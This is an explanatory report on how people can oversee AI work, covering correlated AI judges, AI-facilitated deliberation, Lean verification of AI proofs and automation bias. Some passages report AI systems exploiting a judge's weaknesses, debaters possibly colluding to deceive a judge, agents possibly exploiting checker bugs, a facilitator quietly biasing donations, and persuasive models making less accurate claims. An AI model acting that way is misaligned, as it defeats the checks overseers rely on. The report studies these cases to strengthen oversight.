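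In the experiment by Kenton and colleagues, the judge was a single model that voted eight times on every solution, and averaging its votes did not stop the solver from exploiting its weaknesses. A model can still help check its own work, because it can overlook an error while writing and detect it when asked to look for one. The critic in the Kenton experiment was the same model as the solver, and in the experiment by Saunders and colleagues, a model's critiques of its own output helped people find more flaws.

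Using different models helps somewhat. Carro and colleagues had panels of seven AI judges discuss a debate. Discussion raised accuracy from 58% to 64% on panels that mixed several companies' models, but not on panels of copies of Claude Sonnet 4 (51% before, 48% after). On the uniform panels, outnumbered judges gave up a right answer 16.5% of the time and corrected a wrong one 8.6% of the time. On the mixed panels, the figures were 11.1% and 27.8%. The mixed panels also had assigned personalities and started out more accurate, so the variety of models may not explain the whole difference. Models from different companies also learn from much of the same text. A program that checks formal proofs is more independent, but it can only check work written in formal logic.

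A checker might also share the worker's aims. Engels and colleagues point out that two advanced debaters could cooperate to deceive the judge. Debate tries to prevent this by rewarding each debater at the other's expense, and some evidence suggests that rewards matter more than instructions. Kenton and colleagues told the solver to give wrong answers, but training made it ignore the instruction and solve the problems correctly. They also told the critic to confirm correct solutions, but training made it find fault with everything instead. They call the test mild because an instruction is easier to override than an aim a model has learned.

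Developers can estimate how many errors a checker misses by planting some of their own. Suppose they plant 40 errors in a set of reports and the checker finds 18, or 45%. If it also finds 90 real errors, there were probably about 200, so about 110 remain. This estimate holds only if real errors are as easy to find as planted ones. Errors in a shared blind spot are harder to find, and developers can't plant errors they haven't thought of.

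Interpretability research, which studies a model's internal activity instead of its answers, might reveal what a checker fails to report. One method that Anthropic's agents devised searches the stronger model's internal activity for a pattern that separates true statements from false ones. Combined with other techniques, it recovered 93% of the gap. But the search doesn't identify which side of the pattern means "true", so the method picks the side that matches most of the weak supervisor's labels. If the supervisor is wrong more often than right, the method will label false statements as true.

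## Do groups judge better than individuals, and does AI-assisted deliberation help?

An official who does not trust one checker can ask many people instead. Suppose 101 engineers each read the report on the old dam and vote on whether its conclusion is right. The French mathematician Condorcet worked out in 1785 how reliable such a vote is. If each engineer is right 60% of the time and they err independently of one another, the majority is right about 98% of the time. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) states the general result that if voters are independent and each is right more than half the time, the majority's accuracy rises toward 100% as the group grows.

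The same arithmetic makes a group worse if its members are usually wrong.

| Voters | Majority right if each voter is right 60% of the time | Majority right if each voter is right 40% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 40% |
| 3 | 65% | 35% |
| 11 | 75% | 25% |
| 101 | 98% | 2% |

The right-hand column can apply to reviewers of AI work, because a persuasive but false argument may mislead most of them.

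The margin of the vote also matters. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (2026) gives the chance that a majority is right once the votes are in:

chance = 1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^d),

where p is each voter's accuracy and d is the winning margin. If the 101 engineers split 51 to 50, the majority is right only 60% of the time, so the official learns no more than by asking one engineer. If they split 61 to 40, the majority is almost certainly right.

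The theorem applies only to questions that have a correct answer, such as whether the dam can take the extra load, and not to questions of values, such as how much flood risk the town below should accept.

### When voters make the same mistakes

Real voters are rarely independent. A secret ballot stops them from influencing one another, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that shared evidence, methods and assumptions still lead them to the same errors. All 101 engineers read the same report, and many probably studied the same textbooks.

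Statisticians measure the loss with the effective group size:

effective size = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ),

where n is the number of voters and ρ is the average correlation between their errors. If ρ is 0, one voter's error tells you nothing about anyone else's, and if it is 1, they all err together. With 101 voters and a correlation of 0.1, the effective size is 101/11, or about nine. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) shows that the effective size can never exceed 1/ρ, however many voters join.

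| Correlation between errors | 101 voters count as | Majority right about | Limit for any number of voters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 101 | 98% | none |
| 0.01 | 51 | 93% | 100 |
| 0.1 | 9 | 73% | 10 |
| 0.3 | 3 | 65% | 3.3 |

The accuracy figures assume that each voter is right 60% of the time. They are approximate because the formula is exact for averages but not for majority votes. Even so, a correlation too small for anyone to notice in a meeting removes most of the benefit of a large group. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012) proved a version of the theorem with more realistic assumptions, in which large groups do better than small ones but can still be wrong. Education and discussion matter in this version because adding people no longer makes up for poor judgment.

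AI judges tend to make the same mistakes, so a panel of them can be little better than one. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven companies decide whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The average correlation between their errors was 0.39, which made the nine models equivalent to 2.2 independent judges. The panel was right 72.0% of the time and the best single model 71.8%, whereas nine independent judges of the same quality would have reached about 94%. When all nine models agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time.

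Kohli estimates that ten human annotators would count as about four to six on such tasks. The estimate is rough because it treats the annotators as interchangeable and the answer key came from a vote among 100 of them. The models also date from 2025 or earlier. Still, the comparison suggests a person may add more to an AI panel than another model would, even if the person is less accurate.

### How well do real groups judge?

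In 2010 Anita Woolley and colleagues gave 699 people, working in groups of two to five, tasks such as puzzles, brainstorming and negotiation. Groups that did well on one task tended to do well on others, and a single factor, which the researchers called collective intelligence, explained over 40% of the variation. This factor was only weakly related to the members' own intelligence, and was higher in groups whose members read emotions well and took turns speaking.

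Timothy Bates and Shivani Gupta disputed this in 2017. In their three studies, the members' IQ explained about 80% of the differences between groups, and turn-taking explained little. In 2021, a team that included Woolley reported an analysis of 1,356 groups. They again found a general factor and concluded that how members worked together mattered more than their individual skill. Researchers now have reasonable evidence for some general factor but still dispute its cause. The tasks needed no special training, so the results don't establish whether good teamwork makes up for missing expertise when a group reviews AI-written code.

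Lu Hong and Scott Page made a stronger claim in 2004. In their mathematical model, a randomly chosen group of problem solvers beats a group of the best individual performers, because the best performers search in similar ways and get stuck in the same places. The mathematician Abigail Thompson objected in 2014 that the theorem assumes most of what it concludes. As the pool of candidates grows, the group of top performers turns into copies of a single solver, who by assumption sometimes gets stuck. The theorem also assumes that whenever a solution can be improved, someone in the pool can improve it. Thompson's objection is persuasive, but there is a case for diversity without the theorem, because people who think differently make less correlated errors, which raises the effective group size.

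Forecasting gives the best evidence that organization improves group judgment, because forecasts can be checked against what happens. From 2011 to 2015, the US intelligence community ran a tournament in which thousands of volunteers estimated the chances of events such as elections and wars. Philip Tetlock, whose team won, reports in *Superforecasting* (2015) that forecasters working in teams were 23% more accurate than those working alone. Welton Chang and colleagues found that about an hour of training in probability improved accuracy by 6% to 11%. These are useful gains for little effort, but they come once rather than every six months. Forecasters also got regular scores, whereas someone who approves AI-written code may never learn that it was faulty.

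Discussion can also make a group worse. Jan Lorenz and colleagues (2011) asked 144 students factual questions, such as the length of Switzerland's border, and let them revise their estimates over five rounds. Those who saw other people's estimates moved closer together and became more confident, but the group's average did not become more accurate. In 2017 Joshua Becker and colleagues showed each person the estimates of only a few others, in a network where nobody was central. The group's average became more accurate, because people with accurate estimates changed them less. How information flows in a group therefore seems to matter more than whether its members talk.

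### Can AI get people to share what they know?

At least four of the Boeing employees who represented the FAA knew about the alarming simulator test of the 737 MAX, but the agency made its decisions without that information. Psychologists reproduce this kind of failure with the hidden profile task. Each member of a group gets a different set of facts, which on its own points to the wrong option. The group can find the right option only by combining these facts, but most groups spend their time discussing what everyone already knows.

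AI-assisted deliberation, in which AI summarizes, mediates, translates or drafts for a group, might improve the group's judgment. In *Bringing Everyone to the Table*, Alsobay, Rothschild and colleagues (2025) asked 281 groups of five to choose a city to host a sports event. Some groups had no facilitator, some saw a message asking them to share what they knew, and others had an untrained person or GPT-4o as facilitator. GPT-4o posted every 90 seconds to draw people out and keep track of pros and cons. Groups with the AI shared more information, but neither kind of facilitator significantly improved the decision.

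Córdova, Chiang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making*, got a better result with 138 groups of three, who had to pick the best of three job candidates. Without help, 32.6% of the groups chose correctly, compared with 56.5% of those with an AI facilitator, whether the AI wrote to the whole group or to each member privately. The AI was not told which candidate was best. It summarized the discussion, prompted quiet members and argued for another candidate when the group seemed to be agreeing too soon.

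The two experiments differ in several ways that could explain the results. The later one had smaller groups and used a newer model (GPT-5), which sent a message only when it judged that one would help. GPT-5 also argued against early agreement, which may have mattered because the GPT-4o facilitator had no instruction to do so. Part of the gain may come from how Córdova and colleagues counted success. A group was correct only if all three members chose the best candidate, and groups with AI were much more likely to be unanimous. Some groups may have agreed more easily without understanding the candidates better. Even the groups that shared the most mentioned an average of only 2.3 of the six private facts about the best candidate, compared with 1.7 in groups without AI.

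AI can also prepare people before they meet. In *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection*, Li, Qian and colleagues (2026) had 1,173 Americans discuss disputed policies in 391 groups of three. Beforehand, some spent seven minutes with a chatbot that asked what they knew, what they were assuming and how an opponent might reason. Others answered similar questions alone or watched an unrelated video. Discussions after the chatbot scored higher on a standard index, which covers things like giving reasons and respecting counterarguments. The typical chatbot group outscored about 62% of the video groups. Answering the questions alone helped less. However, the same AI model guided the reflection and scored the discussions, though its scores broadly matched those from a second model and a human check of 108 messages. The index also measures how well people argue, not whether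 they reach the right answer.

### The Habermas Machine

The best-known experiment on AI mediation comes from Google DeepMind. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, built a system called the Habermas Machine, after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, and tested it with 5,734 people in the United Kingdom. It works by holding an imaginary election:

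1. About five people privately write their opinions on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.
2. A language model drafts many possible group statements from those opinions.
3. A second model predicts how each person would rank the drafts, and a voting rule combines the predicted rankings to select the best ones.
4. The participants rank the selected statements themselves and write criticisms of the winner.
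5. The system uses the criticisms to write new statements, and the participants vote again.

In 75 groups, one participant also acted as the mediator and wrote statements, earning a bonus for each one the group preferred to the AI's. Participants preferred the AI's statement 56% of the time. The human mediators were not professionals, and this comparison left out the round of criticism, so the result does not show that AI mediates better than an expert would.

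Tessler and colleagues also found that agreement within groups rose by about eight percentage points, measured as the share of a group on one side of a question minus the share on the other. In a group of five, one person changing sides moves this measure by 40 points, so the average effect is equivalent to one person changing sides in every five discussions. Agreement did not rise in 75 other groups whose members only read one another's opinions. It did seem to rise when groups preferred the human mediator's statement, so the benefit may come from mediation in general.

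The system's statements reflected minority opinions as well as the majority's. Minorities made up 29% of the groups on average. Their opinions had a weight of 29% in the first statements and 36% in the revised ones. Results were similar in a virtual assembly of 200 people chosen to represent the British population. Support for making it easier to seek asylum, for example, rose from 39% to 51%, while opinions on Brexit did not change. The assembly heard no experts, so people may have converged on a view that evidence would have changed.

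Several critics reject consensus as a goal. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) summarizes Volpe's argument that Habermas never thought discussion should aim at consensus, and that a system built to maximize approval may undermine people's freedom to reason together. The DeepMind researchers reply that a group statement can record disagreement as well as agreement. It can, but the system selects the statement it predicts people will like most, which may not be the one that best describes their disagreement.

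### From opinion maps to rules for AI

Polis, an older system, scales to far more people because they do not have to agree on a text. Participants write short statements and vote on other people's, and software groups those who vote alike. *Habermolt* (2026) contrasts the resulting picture of disagreement with the single statement that the Habermas Machine produces. Taiwan's government used Polis in 2015 to gather opinions on how to regulate Uber.

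Polis favors statements that every cluster supports by scoring each statement, roughly, as the product of the shares of each cluster that agree with it. Suppose 80 people belong to one cluster and 20 to another. If 90% of the large cluster and 10% of the small one support a statement, it has 74% approval overall but scores only 0.09. A statement that 60% of each cluster supports has 60% approval overall but scores 0.36, so Polis ranks it higher.

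AI companies have used such methods to ask the public how models should behave. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project used Polis to have about 1,000 Americans propose and vote on rules for a chatbot. Saffron Huang and colleagues trained one model on the resulting rules and another on Anthropic's own. The model trained on the public's rules showed less social bias and did about as well on language and mathematics tests. In 2025 OpenAI compared the views of more than 1,000 people around the world with its rules for its models, found that the two mostly matched, and changed some rules where they did not.

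This is real public influence over AI, but the companies chose the questions and decided which answers to adopt. OpenAI also funded ten teams in 2023 to design ways for the public to take part. In *Bringing AI participation down to scale*, Moats and Ganguly (2025) interviewed some of these teams and concluded that they shared mostly unspoken assumptions. The researchers encouraged forms of participation from outside the technology industry.

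Community Notes, on the social network X, applies a similar idea to facts. Users write notes correcting misleading posts, and other users rate them. X estimates each rating as

overall average + rater's generosity + note's helpfulness + (rater's viewpoint × note's slant),

and shows a note only if the helpfulness term is high enough. A note that pleases one political side gets its good ratings from the last term, which does not count.

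However, Soham De and colleagues (2025) report that 91% of posts with a proposed note end up showing none. They had AI combine several proposed notes into one and used a second model to predict which version people with different views would find helpful. In an experiment with 100 posts, participants preferred the AI's note to the best existing one 75% of the time. X began letting AI systems write notes in 2025, but people still rate them. This saves people effort on writing but gives them more notes to judge.

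### Setting rules and finding faults

Deliberation could help people agree on what AI should do, or find out whether an AI system has done something wrong. The Habermas Machine and the experiments with public rules address the first use, and show that AI can help ordinary people reach positions they accept. There is little evidence that AI helps groups find faults. The hidden profile experiments come closest to testing this, because the groups had to find a correct answer that the AI facilitator did not know. But the groups already had every fact they needed, in a simple list, and nobody was trying to mislead them.

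Finding faults also calls for a different decision rule. Suppose each of the 101 engineers has only a 5% chance of noticing that page 212 uses the strength of new concrete. If they search independently, there is a 99.4% chance that at least one of them notices. Yet a majority vote would almost certainly approve the report, since about 96 engineers would see nothing wrong. The group should let any member stop the approval and show the others the two numbers. This rule causes more false alarms, and somebody has to deal with each one. A mediator that looks for the statement with the broadest support could do harm here by softening the one objection that matters.

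Deliberation also takes too much time to use for every decision. A round with the Habermas Machine takes five people about 15 minutes, or 1.25 person-hours. One round for each of the 30,000 code changes that Anthropic merges in a day would take 37,500 hours, the full working day of nearly 4,700 people. Deliberation is practical for rules, since one rule can govern millions of actions, and for the few individual decisions with very high stakes.

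### Who checks the mediator?

Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, argue that mediation for large groups runs into the same problem as supervising any capable AI. Five people can easily check whether a statement reflects what they wrote, but if an AI condenses 1,000 opinions into a page, nobody can easily tell whether it left some out or made some up. Optimizing for approval could also produce bland statements that nobody objects to.

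They propose several remedies. Other AI systems could criticize the statement or debate it, much as AI critics help people review summaries. Participants could see the system's prediction of their vote and correct it when it is wrong. The system could ask participants more questions when its predictions of their views are uncertain. This would matter most for people whose opinions it predicts poorly, for example because they write in nonstandard English.

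The most promising remedy is to divide the group. Suppose 1,000 residents sit at 100 virtual tables of ten. The AI writes a statement for each table, combines those into ten statements and then combines the ten into one. Each resident can check their own table's statement against its ten opinions, and anyone can trace how that statement changes as the AI combines it with others. The residents share the checking, so no one has to read all 1,000 opinions.

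Dividing the group could also let a minority decide the outcome. If each level simply adopted its majority's view, 216 people out of 1,000 would be enough, with six at each of six tables in each of six clusters. The Habermas Machine gives minorities more weight than this, so the figure is a worst case, but the seating could still affect the outcome. The favorable results from 2024 show only that minorities had influence on average. *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* (2026) argues that a mediator should use a voting rule that guarantees them some influence in every discussion.

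Participants may also misstate their views to influence the result. Tessler and colleagues note that the Habermas Machine assumes people are sincere, but that frequent users might learn which exaggerations shift the outcome. Participants in the experiments had little to gain from doing this, but an AI company or a trade union would have a great deal to gain if the outcome were a binding rule.

Organizers also can't rely on participants to notice a biased mediator. In *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation*, Parisi, Thain and colleagues (2026) had groups of three divide real donations among charities. In the larger of two studies, with 225 groups, AI facilitators did not significantly increase agreement, perhaps because it was already high. But one of them, without being told to, lowered the share going to a women's charity by 5.5 percentage points compared with groups that had no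 facilitator. The size of this shift is uncertain because the researchers had not planned to analyze individual charities. The facilitators often repeated unusual proposals when they summed up the discussion, which may have made those proposals seem more reasonable. Participants preferred having a facilitator and often said it made the discussion more inclusive, although people's shares of the conversation were no more equal. Detecting the shift required a comparison with groups that had no AI, which few real organizations make.

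### Persuasion and loss of diversity

AI can take part in a discussion without changing what people believe. In *Leveraging AI for democratic discourse*, Argyle, Bail and colleagues (2023) gave one person in a divisive online conversation an assistant that suggested ways to reword messages. The other person rated the conversation more highly, and neither person changed their position on policy.

AI can also persuade people. In 2024 Thomas Costello and colleagues had 2,190 Americans who believed a conspiracy theory discuss it with GPT-4. Their belief fell by about 20% on average and was still lower two months later. The AI was arguing for the truth in that study, but AI can also persuade people of falsehoods. Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) tested 19 models on political questions with nearly 77,000 people in Britain and found that the methods that made models most persuasive also tended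 to make their claims less accurate. If a group uses an AI system to help review the system's own work, members may approve the work because the AI argued well for it.

Even an honest and accurate assistant can make a group's judgment worse if everyone uses it. In an experiment by Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser (2024), writers who got story ideas from AI wrote stories that readers rated more highly, but the stories were more alike. When voters think alike, their errors become more correlated. Suppose an assistant raises each of the 101 engineers' accuracy from 60% to 65%, but the correlation between their errors rises from 0.05 to 0.3 because they all consult it. The effective size of the group falls from 17 to three, and the majority's accuracy falls from about 80% to 72%.

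The official can avoid part of this loss by having the engineers record their verdicts before they consult the assistant or one another. The first verdicts stay as independent as they were, and comparing them with the later ones shows how far and in which direction the assistant moved the group.

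## How has mathematics coped with AI proofs it cannot read fast enough?

AI overtook mathematicians in about six months. In May 2026 OpenAI announced that a language model had settled a fairly well-known question in geometry. In August Scientific American reported that neither people nor AI had made progress on the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the prime numbers and the field's most famous open problem. In October OpenAI released 722 papers at once, on 372 open problems. On November 20 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, notes that Terence Tao, one of the world's leading mathematicians, had recently guessed that a proof would come in 2050.

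No group of experts could read all this as fast as it appeared. But mathematicians, unlike people in most professions, had a computer program that could check an argument without understanding it.

### How a proof checker works

A formal proof includes every step, down to the basic rules of logic, while a published proof leaves out steps that experts can fill in. Most mathematicians who write formal proofs use Lean, a programming language and proof checker that dates from 2013.

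A person or an AI writes the proof as code. Lean expands the code into elementary steps, and a small program called the kernel checks whether each step follows from earlier ones under fixed rules. For example, to prove that n² is even whenever n is even, you can write n as 2k and n² as 2(2k²), but the code must also justify each step of that algebra. If any step is invalid, the kernel rejects the proof.

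This is why a short statement can rest on millions of lines that nobody has read. Readers need to understand what the theorem states, but they can skip the proof, because the kernel would have rejected an error in any line. Alpöge's proof has 17 million lines, which would take one person about 24 years of full-time work to read at ten seconds a line.

Formally proving most theorems used to take too much work. The formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to stack spheres, took about 20 work-years (Hales 2026, *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*). AI now writes formal proofs in days or weeks.

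| Theorem | Who wrote the formal proof | Time | Lines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kepler conjecture | People | 20 work-years | 500,000 |
| Fermat's Last Theorem | AI, largely on its own | 11 days | 13 million |
| Classification of finite simple groups | AI agents directed by people | 24 days | 43.1 million |
| Riemann hypothesis | A mathematician with AI | About six weeks | 17 million |

In the first three cases people already had a proof to translate. The Riemann proof was new.

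### What people still have to trust

The kernel itself can have bugs. In July 2026 Ramana Kumar produced a Lean proof that the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem about whole numbers, is false. The proof was wrong, but Lean's kernel accepted it because of a bug. Nanoda, a separately written checker, accepted it too. In *Why is it all in the kernel?*, Paulson (2026) says he knows of no case where an independent checker caught such an error after the main kernel missed it.

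Breitner (2026) reports in *Riemann con leche* that people had found very few serious bugs in Lean's kernel for years, until AI models became good at looking for them. Some mathematicians also worried that an AI agent might exploit a bug instead of writing the proof it was asked for, though Breitner has never seen one do so without being told to. Lean's developers still treat unreviewed AI proofs like deliberately misleading code and recommend the strictest checks for them.

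By mid-October Lean came with four additional kernels. One of them, con-leche, has a formal proof that it cannot accept a false theorem. Claude wrote both the program and its proof under Breitner's close supervision. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) explains that there could still be a bug in the software that turns con-leche into a running program, so Breitner had AI translate con-leche into another language, where the same bug is unlikely to exist. This is slightly circular, because Lean's official kernel checked con-leche's proof, but a false theorem would now have to get past several programs that fail in different ways.

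Every proof also starts from axioms, which are statements accepted without proof. A dishonest or careless author could add the desired conclusion as an extra axiom, but Lean can list every axiom a theorem depends on. Lean's standard axioms are about as safe as the rest of mathematics. *Reflections on Trusting Lean* (2026) cites earlier work showing that Lean's logic is free of contradictions exactly when the same is true of ordinary set theory with an added assumption about very large infinite sets.

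No proof checker can verify that a formal statement means what mathematicians intended. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about mathematics in Lean, gives a version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right at a glance. It states that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for natural numbers a, b and c when n is at least 3. But Lean's natural numbers include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false. This error would do little harm, because nobody could prove the false version. An error that makes a theorem easier to prove is worse, because the proof will pass the checker and the theorem will mean less than people think.

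The Lean code that comes with a paper sometimes proves something other than the paper's main result. Of the 290 theorems in OpenAI's October release that came with Lean code, about 38 had code that did not state the main result. OpenAI had not claimed that it did, but a reader who saw only that a paper came with checked code could easily have assumed that the main result had been checked.

### Certified in a day

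The day after Alpöge released the proof, the people who maintain Lean and its mathematical library, Mathlib, certified it as correct. Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) lists four things they had established:

1. The statement is the right one. It was already in Mathlib, where experts in Lean and number theory had vetted it.
2. The code compiles. Dozens of people had run it and got the same result.
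3. The code proves that statement. Two independent tools compared the theorem with Mathlib's version and found them identical.
4. The proof is valid. Lean's kernel, con-leche and several other checkers accepted it. They worked on an exported copy, so that malicious code hidden in the original could not interfere.

Rubinstein (2026) ran separate checks at the University of Waterloo, reported in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*. The proof used only Lean's three standard axioms, and both Lean's kernel and Nanoda accepted it. On November 25 a group at Anthropic posted a version of about 76,000 lines, less than half a percent of the original length. Six kernels accepted it the next day.

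As oversight of a single result, this is hard to fault. It was fast because people had done the slow work beforehand. Loeffler and Stoll (2025), in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, had written out the formal statement well before anyone had a proof. The Collatz bug had led to better checkers by October, and the four questions had appeared on the Xena blog eight days before Alpöge's announcement. Earlier preparation also allowed the drug law of 1938 to pass quickly.

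Less famous results don't get dozens of volunteers. By mid-November, nobody had asked all four questions about many of the October papers, although anyone could have. More than half of those papers had no Lean code, and three of them have since been retracted because of a sign error.

### Errors in the human record

Human readers also miss errors, so machine checking should not be judged against perfect human reading. The classification of finite simple groups is a complete list of the basic building blocks of symmetry. About 100 mathematicians proved it in more than 500 articles totaling some 15,000 pages. In October 2026 the company Axiom Math released a formal, machine-checked version. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) reports that most of the errors found in the published arguments were typos, mistakes in tables or missing assumptions, but that the team also had to resolve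 34 discrepancies that were more serious. Cureton, Ilin and colleagues report in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean* that one published argument was so flawed that they took another route. The theorem still held, but specialists had relied on that literature for decades without fixing these problems, so machine checking did better on correctness than the human review it supplemented.

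The formal statement gives less assurance here than in the Riemann case. It depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions in a library that AI wrote, and Xena reports that its author had not met anyone who had carefully checked the definitions of the 26 exceptional groups. The best evidence for those definitions is that the proof goes through. If one described the wrong group, the right one would probably be missing from the list, and the theorem would be false and impossible to prove. However, a definition loose enough to admit extra groups would make the theorem easier to prove, and the proof would not reveal the error. Somebody therefore has to read the 5,600 lines, which would take a few weeks of expert work, compared with decades for the whole proof.

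Companies now want to formalize all known mathematics. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) support the aim but think a rushed effort would probably do lasting damage.

### Understanding takes longer

In 1979 Richard DeMillo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis argued that a theorem becomes accepted through a social process, in which people read it, criticize it, generalize it and use it. In *The Industrialization of Noise* (2026), DeMillo and Lipton apply this argument to OpenAI's October release, which they call industrial pollution. They argue that human attention is limited and that a flood of unreadable proofs will exhaust it.

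The Riemann proof counts against part of their argument. Mathematicians declared full confidence in it after one day, when nobody could have read it, so acceptance no longer has to wait for understanding. But people want more from a proof than confirmation that a statement is true. Almost everyone already believed the Riemann hypothesis, and they hoped a proof would contain a new idea that would help with other problems. Williams reports that the proof was so long and rough that nobody could yet tell whether it contained one.

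Rubinstein has been writing a guide to the proof for human readers, with help from several AI models. The November 22 draft was 265 pages long and relied on thirteen assumptions that it did not fully prove. The shorter Lean version may help, but it is still 76,000 lines of code and does not explain the proof.

Written explanations can also differ from what the computer checked. In *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) compared OpenAI's written proof about the equations of fluid flow with the Lean version and found that the two do not correspond. The Lean proof can be valid, but that doesn't show that the paper students will learn from is correct. AI papers can also be hard to read even when they are right. The geometer Mohammed Abouzaid complained to Quanta Magazine about how poorly written a nearly 100-page AI paper was.

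### Selection and training

A checker cannot decide which correct theorems deserve attention. That is the job of conferences such as STOC, one of the most important in theoretical computer science, whose 99-member committee selects the papers for each year's meeting. The committee explains in STOC's *Explaining the New Policies* that AI lets people make progress on important problems without understanding them. It adopted several experimental rules for 2027:

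- Nobody may be an author of more than five submissions.
- Authors give their names, and every submission is public. This also lets reviewers use AI without breaching confidentiality.
- An author must explain the work in a video of 20 to 30 minutes.
- Authors and reviewers may both use AI if they disclose it.

The video rule puts the burden of proof on authors, much as the drug law put it on manufacturers. STOC's *Author Video Instructions* allow a reviewer to reject a paper for a poor talk without considering its technical merits. The presenter must be a visible human author, but AI may help prepare the slides, so a fluent recording is only moderate evidence that the presenter understands the work. Answering questions live would be a harder test.

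The committee had expected 1,200 to 1,600 submissions, or perhaps many more without the new rules. The STOC website lists 1,665, up from about 800 in each of the previous two years. If three committee members read each paper, each member's load rises from about 24 papers to 50. The limit of five probably restrained the most prolific authors, but it doesn't limit how many people submit. Until January 2027, FOCS, the field's other leading conference, is asking its community about changes of its own.

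Many of the young mathematicians who would have to check proofs in twenty years are unsure whether to stay in the field. *Early career researcher responses to AI in math* (2026), a survey by three MIT graduate students, collected 268 anonymous answers from graduate students and postdocs at almost 60 institutions. Nearly 70% had become less likely to remain in academic mathematics, and 76.3% expected more trouble finding an academic post, according to Radar Digital's *AI makes 70% of young mathematicians rethink career* (2026). More than half of those who used AI in their research disliked doing so, according to DeepTech's *青年数学家道心破碎，MIT数学系调研* (2026), yet about 17% of all respondents paid $200 a month for the top version of ChatGPT, often for fear of falling behind. Worried people may have been more likely to answer, and those who are considering leaving may still stay. But the answers were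 collected before the Riemann proof, which probably did not ease their worries.

Mathematicians can now use computing power to check formal proofs for correctness almost as fast as AI produces them. But they still understand new work, select it and train their successors at human speed, and the extra volume has made at least the selection harder.

### Beyond mathematics

Most AI work has no equivalent of a theorem's formal statement. A client who asks an agent for a fair contract or a web page that is easier to use cannot define success in formal logic, and the official with the dam report can't either. A proof could show that the arithmetic follows from the assumed strength of the concrete, but somebody has to drill into the dam to measure that strength.

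Software comes closest, because a program is already a precise object. But even simple requirements are easy to get wrong. Suppose a programmer asks for a proof that a sorting program always returns a list in order. A program that returns an empty list every time would pass. The specification must also require that the output contain the same items as the input.

In 2009 Gerwin Klein and colleagues proved that seL4, the core of an operating system, behaves as its specification requires. The proof took around 20 person-years for about 8,700 lines of C code. Because verification took so much work, for decades developers verified only small and critical programs. AI is changing how much work it takes. Breitner began experimenting with verified checking in late July 2026, and con-leche shipped with Lean by mid-October. If proofs become easy to write, most of the human effort will go into writing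 and reading specifications.

A verified program can still do the wrong thing. Boeing could in principle have proved that the 737 MAX's MCAS software matched its design, but the proof would not have exposed the flaw, which was that the design relied on a single sensor.

Proofs are more promising for showing that a program stays within a limit than for showing that it does its whole task correctly. A company could require proof that an agent's program never sends customer records outside the company's network. To check that limit, a reviewer would read a page or two defining "customer record" and "outside", however long the program was. The reviewer would still have to judge whether the program is useful and whether the definition of a customer record covers backup copies.

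## Does supervising AI weaken the skills that supervision needs?

A reviewer judging whether a definition of "customer record" should cover backup copies has to know how companies use backups, and people mostly learn such things by doing the work. According to Mitchell and colleagues' summary of "Ironies of Automation", a 1983 paper by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, the more an automated system can do, the more its operators lose their skills and their grasp of the situation, so they are least ready to step in when it matters most.

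Some of these failures appear much sooner than others. A reviewer can accept a wrong answer on the first day. Attention may fade within hours, and skills within months or years. A profession that stops training beginners may not run short of experts for a decade.

### Accepting wrong answers

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews the medical evidence, including an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggested ratings they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were right, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

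The AI in the experiment made far more mistakes than real systems do, and no patient's health was at stake. The experiment shows that even experts are susceptible to automation bias, but not how often it causes harm in practice.

People can also overlook something because an AI missed it. In a small eye-tracking experiment, ten British breast-screening readers examined 60 cases with and without AI. Their median detection rate for the cancers that the AI missed was 71% without AI and 39% with it.

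Warning people about faulty AI advice may not be enough. Forty-four physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI still reasoned less accurately when a language model gave them faulty advice. The experiment included no untrained physicians, so it can't show whether the course helped. In another experiment, wrong advice lowered physicians' accuracy about equally whether they thought it came from an AI or a human expert. So part of the problem seems to be how people take advice in general.

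### Do people and AI do better together?

Automation bias would matter less if people corrected more errors than they let through or introduced. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, combinations did better than people alone, by 0.64 standard deviations (Hedges' g), but worse than whichever of people or AI did better alone.

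| Experiments | Combination compared with the better of the two alone (g) |
|---|---|
| All | −0.23 |
| People better than AI | +0.46 |
| AI better than people | −0.54 |
| Choosing among set options | −0.27 |
| Creating something, such as a text | +0.19 (may be due to chance) |

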